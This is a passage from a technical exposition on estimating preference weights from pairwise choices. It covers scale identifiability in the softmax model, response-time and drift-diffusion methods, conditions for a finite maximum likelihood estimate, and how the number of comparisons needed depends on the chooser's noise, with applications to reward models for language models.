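Choosing between gambles doesn't require knowing the scale either. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a risky action that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic, and a safe action with consistently mediocre results. To choose between them, one has to know how much better the good outcome is than the mediocre one, relative to how much worse the catastrophe is. This is a ratio of reward gaps, so the unknown scale cancels. The softmax model makes such ratios identifiable if its assumption about noise holds.

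The scale matters when a decision also depends on something outside the model. Suppose the log-odds of a person choosing a scenic route over a direct one are 2, and the detour uses battery power worth 1 unit of reward. The detour is worth taking if β is 1, because the reward gap is 2, but not if β is 4, because the gap is then 0.5. The best remedy is to include battery use as a feature in the comparisons. Its weight is then learned on the same scale as the others, so the unknown factor cancels.

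The same issue arises with a penalty. Developers often train a language model to maximize its learned reward minus λ times a measure of how far it has drifted from the original model. The ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose two answers start out equally probable, and λ is 1. If their learned rewards differ by 2, the trained model gives the better answer 88% of the time. If the annotators had the same tastes but were half as consistent, the learned rewards would differ by 1, and the model would give the better answer 73% of the time. Developers can compensate by tuning λ, since only the ratio of the reward to λ matters.

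Comparisons of reward between people are harder to correct. Suppose Ana's log-odds favor a comedy by 2 and Ben's favor a drama by 1, so adding them selects the comedy. But if Ana's consistency is 4 and Ben's is 0.5, dividing by consistency gives reward gaps of 0.5 for Ana and 2 for Ben, and the drama gives them more reward in total. Rescaling each person's weights to length 1 is a decision about fairness that depends on the choice of features and units, and it doesn't show who cares more.

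How much this can cost is clearest for large anonymous groups. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, consider a planner who wants the option with the highest average reward across people with different tastes. They cite a result by Gölz and colleagues for the worst possible population. Even with infinitely many choices, the best option's average reward can exceed that of the planner's pick by a factor of at least

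(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 1.3 at β = 2 and about 5 at β = 10, in the reward units of that result. Everyone in this population has the same consistency. The planner fails because a single choice says too little about how strongly each person feels.

### What response times add

People tend to answer more slowly when two options are close in value. Psychologists have found this pattern when people judge which of two numbers is larger and when they choose between favorite colors. Answering speed might therefore show how large the reward gap is, separately from how often the person errs.

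Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) use this idea in *Time Will Tell* to address a more basic problem. Without some assumption about the shape of the noise, we cannot even tell from choice frequencies which option has the higher average reward. In their example, a person whose appetite for risk fluctuates chooses between 1 unit of money for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20 units. The person takes the safe option 60% of the time, but the gamble has the higher average utility because when the person prefers it, they tend to prefer it strongly.

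Response times can rule out this kind of reversal. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that each answer is faster the larger the momentary gap in reward, without specifying the formula. If the less frequent choice is not too fast, it cannot come from large reward gaps. More precisely, A has at least as high an average reward as B if, for every time limit, the person picks A within the limit at least as often as B. This result still holds with extra random variation in speed, as long as that variation is independent of the reward gap and the noise in reward is symmetric with no upper limit.

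If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank the *sizes* of reward gaps. When a person chooses A over B with probability p above one half, the time to compare across pairs is the (1 − p)/p quantile of the response times for A. For p = 80%, that is the time by which the person has given the fastest quarter of their A answers. A shorter time means a larger gap, provided that reward gaps affect response speed in the same way for every pair.

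Response times do not recover the missing scale. If every momentary gap is multiplied by 10, and a gap of 10 now produces the speed that a gap of 1 produced before, the choices and response times stay the same and the assumptions still hold. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that response times add nothing for an analyst who already accepts the softmax model and has plenty of choice data.

Recovering the scale requires an exact formula relating reward to response speed. The most popular candidate is the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at a rate v, equal to the reward gap, with random fluctuations that have a variance of 1 per unit of time. The person picks the first option if the evidence reaches +b and the second if it reaches −b. If we ignore response times, the choices follow the softmax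 rule with β = 2b, so a more cautious person, who waits for more evidence, chooses more consistently.

| Boundary b | Reward gap v | First option chosen | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 3.05 |

These two people choose identically, but the second takes four times as long. The log-odds equal 2bv, where v is the drift and b is the boundary. If each choice is scored as +1 or −1, the average score divided by the mean response time is v/b. Together, the product bv and the ratio v/b determine v and b. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also combines choices with response times in this model, but fixes the boundary at 1/2, which assumes a β of 1. Echenique and colleagues estimate the boundary from the frequency of the very fastest answers, which depends mainly on the distance to the boundary because the drift has had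 little time to act.

The most basic of the method's three weak points is its assumption that random fluctuations have the same variance in everyone. If a person's reward gap, boundary and fluctuations all double, their choices and response times stay the same. Response times can therefore separate caution from the ratio of reward to internal noise, but not reward from the noise itself, so part of the original ambiguity remains. The comparison between Ana and Ben is valid only if their minds are equally noisy, which neither choices nor response times can show.

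Reading time is a more practical difficulty. Suppose the first person in the table spends 1 unit of time reading the options before weighing them, and the analyst overlooks this. The same calculation then gives a reward gap of 0.66 instead of 1, and a boundary of 1.52. Echenique and colleagues show how to correct for a reading time that is the same for every answer, but they leave randomly varying reading times for future work. For long language-model answers, reading could easily take up most of the recorded time.

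Their method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If people differ, the estimate converges to the lowest boundary among them. They suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, such as people who used the same interface.

Echenique and colleagues tested the response-time method on real data from 98 people who made 13,793 choices between a smaller payment today and $10 later. With 5,000 of those choices, the method estimated the direction of the average preference to within about 4 degrees, compared with 6 to 7 degrees for the softmax fit to choices alone. This is good evidence that response times carry useful information about direction. The test provides no evidence about scale, because it compared only directions and its target was itself an average of softmax fits to each person's choices.

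Response times are at least easy to collect. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that even experiments not designed to study them usually record time stamps from which they can be calculated.

### Asking how strong the preference is

The learner could also ask whether a preference is slight or clear, but people may use these words differently, just as they answer at different speeds. Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to avoid comparing such signals between people. It sorts comparisons into groups, for example one for each annotator, and uses only the order of the signals within each group.

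Write s for the log-odds that the current weights give to the recorded answer. If a group contains two comparisons, and the signal suggests that the first preference was stronger, ResponseRank maximizes

[exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1)] × [exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)].

The first factor increases as s₁ grows relative to s₂. The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison between two equally good options, which keeps both preferences in the right direction. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the ordinary softmax likelihood. Kaufmann and colleagues note that rankings of this kind can determine a reward function up to a linear transformation, so its unit remains arbitrary. The method aims to estimate relative gaps better from fewer answers.

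In simulations with artificial response times and annotators who worked at different speeds, a method that used both choices and response times matched a choice-only model with 61% to 83% as much data. A rival method that converted response times directly into reward gaps did worse than the choice-only model because it treated slow annotators as indifferent.

The results with real annotators were mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model answers, with four annotations per comparison. They trained reward models with 30 random splits of the data and tested them on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models.

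| Signal of strength | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with choices alone |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 percentage points higher |
| Stated strength (slight or clear) | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Response time | Performed poorly |

The model that used agreement as its signal also needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match the choice-only model's final score. But agreement among annotators is a kind of choice frequency. It adds information about how lopsided each comparison is, but by the proof above it cannot separate strong preferences from consistent choosing. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that response times were uninformative because the annotators also had to rate several qualities and write justifications, which made the recorded times longer. Simpler annotation tasks might give better results.

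Money could serve as a shared unit for strength of preference. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that feedback about how strongly people prefer an answer produced language models that people preferred. It proposes studying how much people would pay, out of a fixed budget, to get one answer instead of another. Such payments would put the learned reward on the same scale as a cost in dollars, which is enough to decide about the scenic route. They would settle the choice between Ana's comedy and Ben's drama only if a dollar were worth the same to both of them.

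## Why perfectly consistent choices give no finite estimate

In the thirty-answer example, the person gave both possible answers to every question at least once. If the learner instead asks only whether the person wants one unit of feature 2 or nothing, and the person chooses feature 2 all 100 times, the probability of those answers is σ(θ₂)¹⁰⁰. This probability keeps rising toward 1 as θ₂ increases, so no finite θ₂ maximizes it.

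| θ₂ | Chance of choosing feature 2 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90% | −10.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | −0.67 |
| 10 | 99.995% | −0.0045 |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | −0.0000002 |

So there is no maximum likelihood estimate. Newton's method never converges. It adds a little over 1 to θ₂ at every step, and a program that stops once the log-likelihood barely changes will report whatever value θ₂ has reached. The usual warning sign is a very large standard error, which is about 15 at θ₂ = 10 and about 2,200 at θ₂ = 20.

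The hundred answers still suggest a lower limit on the log-odds, because an unbroken run would happen less than 5% of the time if the true value were below about 3.5. But they set no upper limit, and *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) points out that separation is not evidence that the true probabilities are exactly 0 or 1. Separation is also common in short lists. The person in the running example takes feature 2 only 90% of the time, but would still choose it every time in 35% of ten-answer lists.

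### The condition for a finite estimate

*Separation* means that some nonzero vector v agrees with every recorded choice, meaning y v·x ≥ 0 for each one. It is *complete* if some such v strictly favors the chosen option every time, and *quasi-complete* if every such v ties the two options in at least one choice. If the feature differences span the whole space, so that θ is identifiable, then a finite maximum likelihood estimate exists exactly when there is no separation.

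One half of the proof uses the gradient from earlier, Σ σ(−y θ·x) y x. Its dot product with a separating v is

Σ σ(−y θ·x) (y v·x).

No term is negative, and at least one is positive because the x's span the space. So a small move along v from any θ raises the log-likelihood, and no θ maximizes it.

For the other half, suppose that no vector separates the answers.

1. Every direction u of length 1 then contradicts at least one answer, so the smallest value of y u·x is negative.
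2. That smallest value varies continuously with u, and the directions form a closed, bounded set. So there is some c > 0 such that every direction has an answer with y u·x ≤ −c.
3. At a θ of length L, that answer has probability at most σ(−cL), which is less than e^(−cL). The whole list can't be more probable than one of its answers.
4. At θ = 0 the list of n answers has probability 2^(−n). Any θ longer than (n ln 2)/c does worse than that, so the search can stay inside a ball of that radius, where a continuous function has a maximum.

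Little of this depends on the softmax curve. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) proves that the same condition holds for a broad family of choice models, including Thurstone's model with normal noise. The main exception is noise with a limited range, where a finite maximum can exist despite separation.

Quasi-complete separation is easier to miss. Suppose we add ten answers about feature 1 to the hundred about feature 2, and the person chooses feature 1 over nothing in seven of the ten. The vector v = (0, 1) ties on these ten answers and agrees with the other hundred. As θ₂ goes to infinity, θ₁ converges to ln(7/3), about 0.85, which is a sensible estimate. But rescaling to length 1 gives w = (0, 1), so feature 1 appears to have no weight.

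A computer can check for separation before fitting. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) uses a linear program that maximizes Σ y v·x while keeping every y v·x at or above zero and every entry of v between −1 and 1. If the maximum is above zero, there is separation, and the maximizing v is a separating vector.

### Many features, few mistakes

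A long list of features makes separation likely whatever the person is like. If there are no more answers than features, and the feature differences are linearly independent, the learner can solve y v·x = 1 for all the answers at once. Even a person who flips coins then looks perfectly consistent. For coin-flip answers and feature differences drawn from a continuous distribution, a classical formula that Chardon and colleagues credit to Wendel gives the chance of separation exactly:

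2^(−(n−1)) × Σ C(n−1, k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1.

With 10 features that is 50% for 20 answers, 3% for 30 and 0.05% for 40.

A very consistent chooser causes separation even with one feature. If the person makes no mistakes, w itself gives the chosen option the higher score in every comparison. Suppose the feature differences are Gaussian, scaled to have variance 1 in every direction. For large β, the person then picks the worse option with probability about 0.55/β, so it takes roughly 2β comparisons to see one mistake.

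The effects of the two causes also multiply. Answers to lopsided questions hardly constrain θ, since any direction near w predicts them correctly. Only questions with log-odds within a few units of zero are close to coin flips, and they make up a fraction of order 1/β of the total. Preventing separation takes a number of these questions proportional to d, and therefore a total number of comparisons proportional to βd.

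Chardon and colleagues prove that this is the right order. For Gaussian feature differences and a person who follows the softmax rule, there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that

- if n ≥ c₁β(d + log 1/δ), a finite estimate exists with probability at least 1 − δ;
- if n ≤ c₂β(d + log 1/δ), it exists with probability at most 1 − δ, provided that d is at least 70 and δ at most 1/e.

Here β is the true consistency or e (about 2.72), whichever is larger. The log 1/δ term accounts for the comparisons needed before mistakes appear, and it doesn't grow with the number of features. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so it shows how the required number of comparisons scales but doesn't give that number for a particular case. The same number of comparisons, up to constants, also makes the estimate accurate. According to *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson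 model* (2026), this is an exception among models of this kind. In Poisson regression, an estimate can exist with far fewer observations than it needs to be accurate.

Candès and Sur had already found the constant for large problems. They let n and d grow together with d/n approaching a fixed ratio κ. Below a threshold h(β) the chance that an estimate exists tends to 1, and above it the chance tends to 0. The threshold is

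h(β) = min over t of E[(tV − Z)₊²],

where Z is a standard normal variable, V is another one multiplied by the person's answer (+1 or −1) to a question whose log-odds are β times that variable, and the plus sign replaces negative values by zero. Evaluating the formula numerically gives the number of comparisons per feature at which the switch happens:

| β | h(β) | Comparisons per feature |
|---|---|---|
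| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 20 |

For a consistent chooser, the threshold is close to β comparisons per feature. With 100 features and β = 10, that is about 1,000 comparisons. If the person makes only 500, about 27 of the answers will contradict the true weights w, but some other weight vector will almost certainly agree with all 500.

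In simulations with 4,000 observations, Candès and Sur found the switch where the formula predicted. Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models*, note that correlations between the features don't move it, as long as β is taken to be the standard deviation of the log-odds. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) proves a similar switch for other noise models and for a wider family of bell-shaped feature distributions.

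The Gaussian assumption matters, though, because it guarantees some close calls, meaning questions with log-odds near zero. A learner who only asks about one unit of feature 2 gets none, and the wait for the first mistake then grows exponentially with β. Chardon and colleagues show that light tails alone don't rule out this exponential growth. When each entry of x is +1 or −1 at random, whether it occurs depends on w. If one feature has all the weight, every question has log-odds of plus or minus β, but if the weight is spread over many features, the log-odds are nearly Gaussian.

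Items with their own separate rewards, such as chess players, have a simpler version of the condition. Bong and Rinaldo trace it to Zermelo and Ford: however one splits the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. An undefeated player breaks the rule and gets an infinite rating. Bong and Rinaldo also give a condition that a learner can check in advance. If n comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs of d items, and the best item beats the worst with odds of M to 1, their result implies that

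n ≥ (d − 1) log d × (1 + M)²/M

is enough for an estimate to exist with probability at least 1 − 2/√d. For 100 items and odds of 9 to 1 that is about 5,100 comparisons, or roughly one per pair, for a guarantee of only 80%. M is the exponential of the largest log-odds, so the requirement is again exponential. When one item stands far above the rest this is unavoidable, because that item has to lose at least once.

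### What the answers still show

The vectors that agree with every choice form a cone. Suppose the person from the running example always takes feature 1 over nothing, feature 2 over nothing, and feature 2 over feature 1. Then v₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≥ v₁, so the direction lies between (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), a range of 45 degrees. If the person also prefers 2 units of feature 2 to 3 units of feature 1, and 3 units of feature 1 to 1 unit of feature 2, then v₂ lies between 1.5 and 3 times v₁, which narrows the range to about 15 degrees. Further questions could make the cone arbitrarily narrow, but they would not determine the vector's length.

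The cone is sure to contain w only if the person made no mistakes. In the example with 100 features, the cone doesn't contain w, but you can't tell this from the answers.

Kuchelmeister and van de Geer (2023), in *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples*, bound the error in the estimated direction when noise is low. They assume normal noise and Gaussian features, and cap the length of the estimate at a large number. When β is at least of the order of n/(d log n), the error in direction is at most of the order of (d log n)/n, the same rate as with no noise. The estimated length is then at least of the order of n/(d log n). They say the constants are too large for the result to be of practical use in small samples.

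### What each remedy assumes

A learner who needs a finite β has to bring in something besides the answers. On the hundred unanimous choices, common remedies give very different results:

| Remedy | Setting | Estimated log-odds | Implied mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length bound | at most 10 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Ridge penalty | λ = 1 | 3.4 | 1 in 30 |
| Ridge penalty | λ = 0.01 | 7.2 | 1 in 1,400 |
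| Firth's method | none | 5.3 | 1 in 200 |
| Early stopping | 1,000 steps with multiplier 0.01 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |

A *length bound* assumes that the length of β is at most some number. Under separation, the estimate's length always equals that number, so the assumption determines it. Bong and Rinaldo object that in many settings nobody knows such a bound beforehand. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer still prefer it to a ridge penalty, because a generous bound doesn't change the estimate when a finite one exists, while the penalty always shrinks it.

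The *ridge penalty* is equivalent to a prior under which very consistent people are rare, and λ sets how rare. Other priors also work, but a flat prior on θ₂ does not, because the likelihood stays near 1 as θ₂ grows. The posterior would then integrate to infinity, so it could not be a probability distribution.

*Firth's method* has no setting to choose. *On functional logistic regression via RKHS's* (Berrendero, Bueno-Larraz and Cuevas, 2018) describes it as giving each recorded answer a small share of the opposite answer, which makes separation impossible. In this example the shares add up to half a choice for feature 2 and half against it, so the estimate is ln(100.5/0.5). Using the method amounts to assuming that the person errs about once in every 2n answers, which is a reasonable guess after n answers without a mistake.

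The assumption behind *early stopping* is the hardest to notice. Gradient ascent from zero reaches log-odds of about 4.6 after 100 steps, 6.9 after 1,000 and 9.2 after 10,000, so the person's apparent consistency depends on how long the program ran. Even with more steps, the direction of the weights doesn't depend only on the person's answers. Deng et al. (2019), in *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, find that past the threshold, gradient descent performs like the *max-margin* solution, the direction v whose smallest y v·x is largest. For the careful person's first three answers, that direction is (0.45, 0.89). If the question about feature 2 against feature 1 had offered two units of each, the cone would be the same, but the max-margin direction would be (0.55, 0.83).

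There are also formulas that correct the upward bias in the length of the estimated weight vector when there are many features, but *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes that they don't apply when no finite estimate exists.

Asking about options that are closer in reward is the remedy that needs no outside assumption about β. In the earlier example, the person chose feature 2 over nothing all hundred times and feature 1 over nothing seven times out of ten. If we add ten choices between the two features and the person picks feature 2 in eight of them, the two choices of feature 1 are enough to end the separation. The maximum likelihood estimate is then θ = (1.62, 4.29), with a β of 4.6, even though the person still always chose feature 2 over nothing.

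## How the number of comparisons depends on the chooser's noise

A finite estimate can still be far from the truth. In the thirty-answer example, the estimated direction was off by about 6 degrees, but we can calculate that only because we know the true weights. A real learner has to judge the likely error from the answers alone, using the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. The flatter the log-likelihood is around the peak, the wider the range of weights that fit the answers almost equally well. The person's consistency affects this curvature, and therefore how many comparisons the learner needs.

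### From curvature to standard errors

Each comparison adds its *Fisher information*, p(1−p) x xᵀ, to the curvature matrix J. Fisher information measures how much the answer narrows down θ. With many answers, the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true θ, with covariance matrix J⁻¹.

1. The estimate differs from the true θ by about J⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the log-likelihood at the true θ. This is one Newton step.
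2. Each answer adds (1−p)x to g if the person picks the first option and −px if they pick the second. The average of this term is zero, and its covariance is p(1−p) x xᵀ.
3. The covariance of g is therefore J, and the covariance of J⁻¹g is J⁻¹JJ⁻¹ = J⁻¹.

The *standard error* of a weight is the square root of its diagonal entry in J⁻¹. For the thirty answers, the estimated weights of 0.84 and 2.22 have standard errors of 0.61 and 0.75. The estimated consistency β is 2.37, with a standard error of 0.83. The direction has a standard error of about 12 degrees, so the error of 6 degrees was not unusual.

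If we repeat one question whose two options differ only by one unit of one feature, J is a single number, and the standard error of the estimated weight after m answers is 1/√(m p(1−p)).

| Log-odds (the scaled weight) | First option chosen | Standard error after 100 answers | Answers for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.20 | 40,000 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.21 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 510 |
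| 2.4 | 92% | 0.36 | 230 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.75 | 350 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 5.5 | 4,700 |

The learner needs many comparisons when the person is either very noisy or very consistent. A very noisy person's answers give the log-odds to within 0.2, but the log-odds themselves are smaller than that. The learner can only tell log-odds of 8 from log-odds of 7 by counting mistakes, and a very consistent person almost never makes one. The last row is also optimistic, because 4,700 answers would contain only one or two mistakes on average, which is too few for the normal approximation to work.

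### The ratio of two weights

What the learner often wants is a trade-off, such as how many units of feature 1 are worth one unit of feature 2. Suppose the person from the running example answers m questions about feature 1 against nothing and m about feature 2 against nothing. The two estimates are independent, so the squared relative errors add up:

(relative standard error of θ₂/θ₁)² ≈ 1/(m θ₁² p₁(1−p₁)) + 1/(m θ₂² p₂(1−p₂)).

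With θ = (ln 3, ln 9) and choice frequencies of 75% and 90%, the right-hand side is (4.42 + 2.30)/m. For a 10% standard error, this must equal 0.01, so m must be about 670, which is large for learning that one feature counts about twice as much as another. If the person chose less consistently, so that both components of θ were halved, m would rise to about 1,870.

| β | First option chosen (feature 1, feature 2) | Answers per question |
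|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 57%, 63% | 6,800 |
| 1.23 | 63%, 75% | 1,870 |
| 2.46 | 75%, 90% | 670 |
| 4.91 | 90%, 98.8% | 660 |
| 9.83 | 98.8%, 99.98% | 8,900 |

In the noisy rows, halving β multiplies the number of comparisons needed by nearly four. Doubling β from 2.46 barely reduces the number, and doubling it again increases it sharply, because the person then chooses feature 2 almost every time. The high count in the last row comes from asking only a fixed pair of questions. Even at β = 2.46, adding the question that compares feature 2 with feature 1 would halve the total number of answers, to about 660, and better-chosen questions could lower it further.

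### Three noise regimes

If the questions vary enough to include close calls, greater consistency does help the learner find the direction of w. Hsu and Mazumdar (2024), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, work out how much. They assume Gaussian feature differences with variance 1 in every direction, and a person who follows the softmax rule. Their target is an estimated direction within distance ε of w, where both vectors have length 1. An ε of 0.1 is about 5.7 degrees. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the best possible method needs this many comparisons:

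| Chooser | Range of β | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | below about 1 | d/(β²ε²) |
| Moderate | between about 1 and 1/ε | d/(βε²) |
| Nearly error-free | above about 1/ε | d/ε |

Fisher information explains the first two rows. An error in w's direction changes θ = βw by β times as much, so the information about the direction is β² times the average of p(1−p). When the chooser is noisy, every answer is close to a coin flip, so p(1−p) is near 1/4. The information per comparison is then about β²/4, and the squared error after n comparisons, summed over d − 1 independent directions, is about 4(d − 1)/(β²n). Setting this equal to ε² and solving for n gives the first rate.

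For a moderately consistent chooser, only the close calls carry much information. As before, they make up a fraction of order 1/β of the questions, so the average of p(1−p) falls to about 0.4/β. Multiplying by β² gives about 0.4β. As β grows, fewer answers are informative, but each of those locates the direction more precisely, and this gain outweighs the loss.

A nearly error-free chooser needs a different argument, because the normal approximation no longer holds. Two directions at a small angle α rank the options differently in a fraction α/π of Gaussian comparisons. A direction at that angle from the true one therefore matches all n answers with probability about e^(−nα/π). The number of clearly different wrong directions grows exponentially with d, so the learner can only rule them all out once nα is of order d. The error is then of order d/n instead of √(d/n), and halving it takes twice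 as many comparisons instead of four times as many. The chooser's few mistakes don't change this as long as they are rarer than the comparisons that distinguish a wrong direction from the true one, which is why the boundary is at β = 1/ε.

Whether a person counts as nearly error-free therefore depends on the target ε. With d = 10 and β = 10, a person is at the boundary when ε = 0.1, and learning their weights takes on the order of 100 comparisons. When ε = 0.01, the same person is only moderately consistent and needs on the order of 10,000 comparisons, whereas an error-free person would need about 1,000.

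The table below gives the rates for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. The last column includes the constant factors that the rates omit, using the large-sample formula (d − 1)/(ε²β² × average p(1−p)).

| β | Regime | Rate without constants or logarithms | Large-sample formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | noisy | 100,000 | 360,000 |
| 1 | noisy or moderate | 1,000 | 4,400 |
| 10 | moderate or nearly error-free | 100 | 230 |

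So the constants change the count by a factor of two to four here. The formula is least reliable in the last row, where 230 comparisons are not far above the roughly 100 needed for a finite estimate to exist. The proven lower bound is much weaker than either column, at about 15 comparisons for β = 1. The theorem is good evidence about how the count changes with β, but its bound is too loose to help decide how many people to recruit.

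Hsu and Mazumdar use a different estimator in each of the three regimes, and none requires knowing β. For noisy choosers, they average the vectors y x, the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one, and rescale the result to length 1. This average points in the direction of the gradient at θ = 0, so with a very noisy person and evenly spread questions, the first step of gradient ascent estimates the direction of the weights about as well as any method can. The number of comparisons this estimator needs stops improving once β passes 1.

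For more consistent choosers, the estimate is the unit vector w that minimizes the sum of max(0, −y w·x), the total amount by which w contradicts the answers. This sum is the negative logarithm of the surrogate likelihood from robotics, min(1, exp(y θ·x)), with θ restricted to length 1, so the estimate is the surrogate's peak among unit vectors. The surrogate's peak was misleading on the thirty answers, but the theorem shows that with Gaussian questions and β above 1, it is close to the best possible estimate, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem covers only the peak, while robot learners usually average over the posterior.

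For nearly error-free choosers, minimizing the number of contradicted answers is enough. Finding that minimum can be very hard in practice, and Hsu and Mazumdar left open whether maximum likelihood, which is easy to compute, does as well as their estimators. Chardon and colleagues have since settled this for the moderate regime. Once n is a large enough multiple of βd, the maximum likelihood direction has an error of order √(d/(βn)), the best possible rate, with no logarithmic factors.

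### Consistency helps the direction and hurts the length

A more consistent chooser makes w easier to estimate and β harder. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer prove bounds for both. In their setting the person picks the first option when w·x plus normal noise with standard deviation σ is positive (a *probit* model), and the learner fits the softmax model anyway. The fit still gives the right direction in the long run, and when σ is small its length settles near 1.8/σ, so σ plays the role of 1/β up to a constant. With that substitution, if β is at most of the order of n/(d log n), their bounds are

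error in direction ≲ √(d log n/(βn)), error in length ≲ √(β³ d log n/n).

Making the person four times as consistent, by quadrupling β, halves the first bound and multiplies the second, which is on the error in length, by eight. The second bound therefore doubles as a share of β.

Under the softmax model, the information about β again comes mostly from the close calls, where w·x is at most of order 1/β. There are of order n/β of these questions. Changing β shifts their log-odds by an amount proportional to w·x, so each gives information of order (w·x)², or 1/β². The total information about β is therefore of order n/β³. The same questions give more information about the direction of w because their feature differences can be large in every direction except along w.

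Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, sharpen the bound on length for softmax choosers with Gaussian features and β of at least 1. They show that no method can beat an error of order √(β³/n), even if someone tells the learner the exact direction of w. For maximum likelihood they prove a bound of order √(β³/n) + β²d/n, up to logarithms. The second term appears to be an upward bias, so that people look more consistent than they are. For a fixed β and many features, they calculate this bias as approximately

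d / (2βn × E[Z² p(1−p)]),

where Z is a standard normal variable and p is the choice probability at log-odds βZ. In their simulations the formula also predicts the average overestimate when n and d are not proportional to each other. That the bias is always at least of this order remains a conjecture.

For 10 features and 1,000 comparisons, the large-sample formulas give these errors:

| β | Error in direction | Standard error of β | Upward bias of β |
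|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12° | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 5° | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 3° | 0.90 | 0.41 |

The bias is easy to overlook because the standard error doesn't include it. With 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, the bias at β = 10 would still be 0.41, but the standard error would fall to 0.29. The estimate would then look precise but would usually be too high.

Chen and Mazumdar remove the dependence on d by splitting the answers into blocks. They use one block to estimate the direction and another to estimate the length along it. Because the estimated direction is slightly wrong, the estimated length is too short, and they then correct for this. The method achieves the best possible rate, and it beat maximum likelihood in their simulations.

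### Bounds for any set of comparisons

Real comparisons are rarely Gaussian. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for any list of feature differences. Suppose no option's feature vector is longer than L, and the learner considers only scaled weights of length at most B. No comparison can then have log-odds above M = 2LB. If the feature differences span the space, then with probability at least 1 − δ the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies

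√(average of ((θ̂ − θ)·x)²) ≤ (C/γ) √((d + log 1/δ)/n), with γ = 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)).

The left side is the typical error in the predicted log-odds, averaged over the comparisons the person actually answered. C is an unspecified constant. (The printed lemma has LB in place of 2LB, but its proof uses 2LB, since two vectors of length L can differ by 2L.)

The number of comparisons needed for a given error is proportional to 1/γ², which is about 90 for M = 2, about 3,200 for M = 4 and nearly 500 million for M = 10.

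1. The random part of the gradient is at most of order √((d + log 1/δ)/n), because no single answer contributes more than one x.
2. The curvature contributed by each comparison is p(1−p), which is never below γ, its value at the largest possible log-odds.
3. The error is at most the gradient divided by the curvature, so it is at most the bound in step 1 divided by γ.

The second step treats every comparison as the most lopsided one allowed. If many questions are nearly even, their p(1−p) is near 1/4 and the true error is far smaller. The first step also overstates the error, because lopsided questions have predictable answers and add little noise to the gradient. Even if every comparison had log-odds of M, the large-sample count would grow like 1/γ, not 1/γ².

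Research on Gaussian comparisons shows how much of the exponential growth can come from the analysis. Chardon and colleagues review earlier guarantees that a finite, accurate estimate exists. A 2020 guarantee, which covers more general designs, requires a number of comparisons exponential in β, while a 2021 guarantee by Ostrovskii and Bach requires roughly β⁸d. With the same chooser and estimator, Chardon and colleagues use a better proof to show a guarantee that requires only βd.

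If the design contains no close calls, the exponential growth is unavoidable, because no better analysis can make the chooser's first mistake come sooner. When M in the bound is large, it is therefore worth checking the fitted log-odds of the actual questions. The bound is probably far too pessimistic if most of them lie between −3 and 3, but it may be realistic if nearly all exceed 6 in magnitude.

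Reward ranges may be very large for language models. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that one answer to a prompt can be so much better than another that nearly everyone prefers it, which implies a very large range under the softmax model. For algorithms that collect new comparisons while they train a model, all earlier guarantees depended exponentially on the reward range, and researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable. The paper disproves the conjecture with an algorithm that chooses its comparisons differently. It also argues that the exponential dependence was a weakness of the earlier algorithms, not just of their proofs.

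### Why the highest estimated reward can be a bad choice

The bound of Zhu and colleagues controls the error only on comparisons like those the person answered. An option with a rarely tested feature can still get a badly wrong score. They demonstrate this with four options, three features and true scaled weights of (−1, 0.1, 0.9):

| Option | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
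| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

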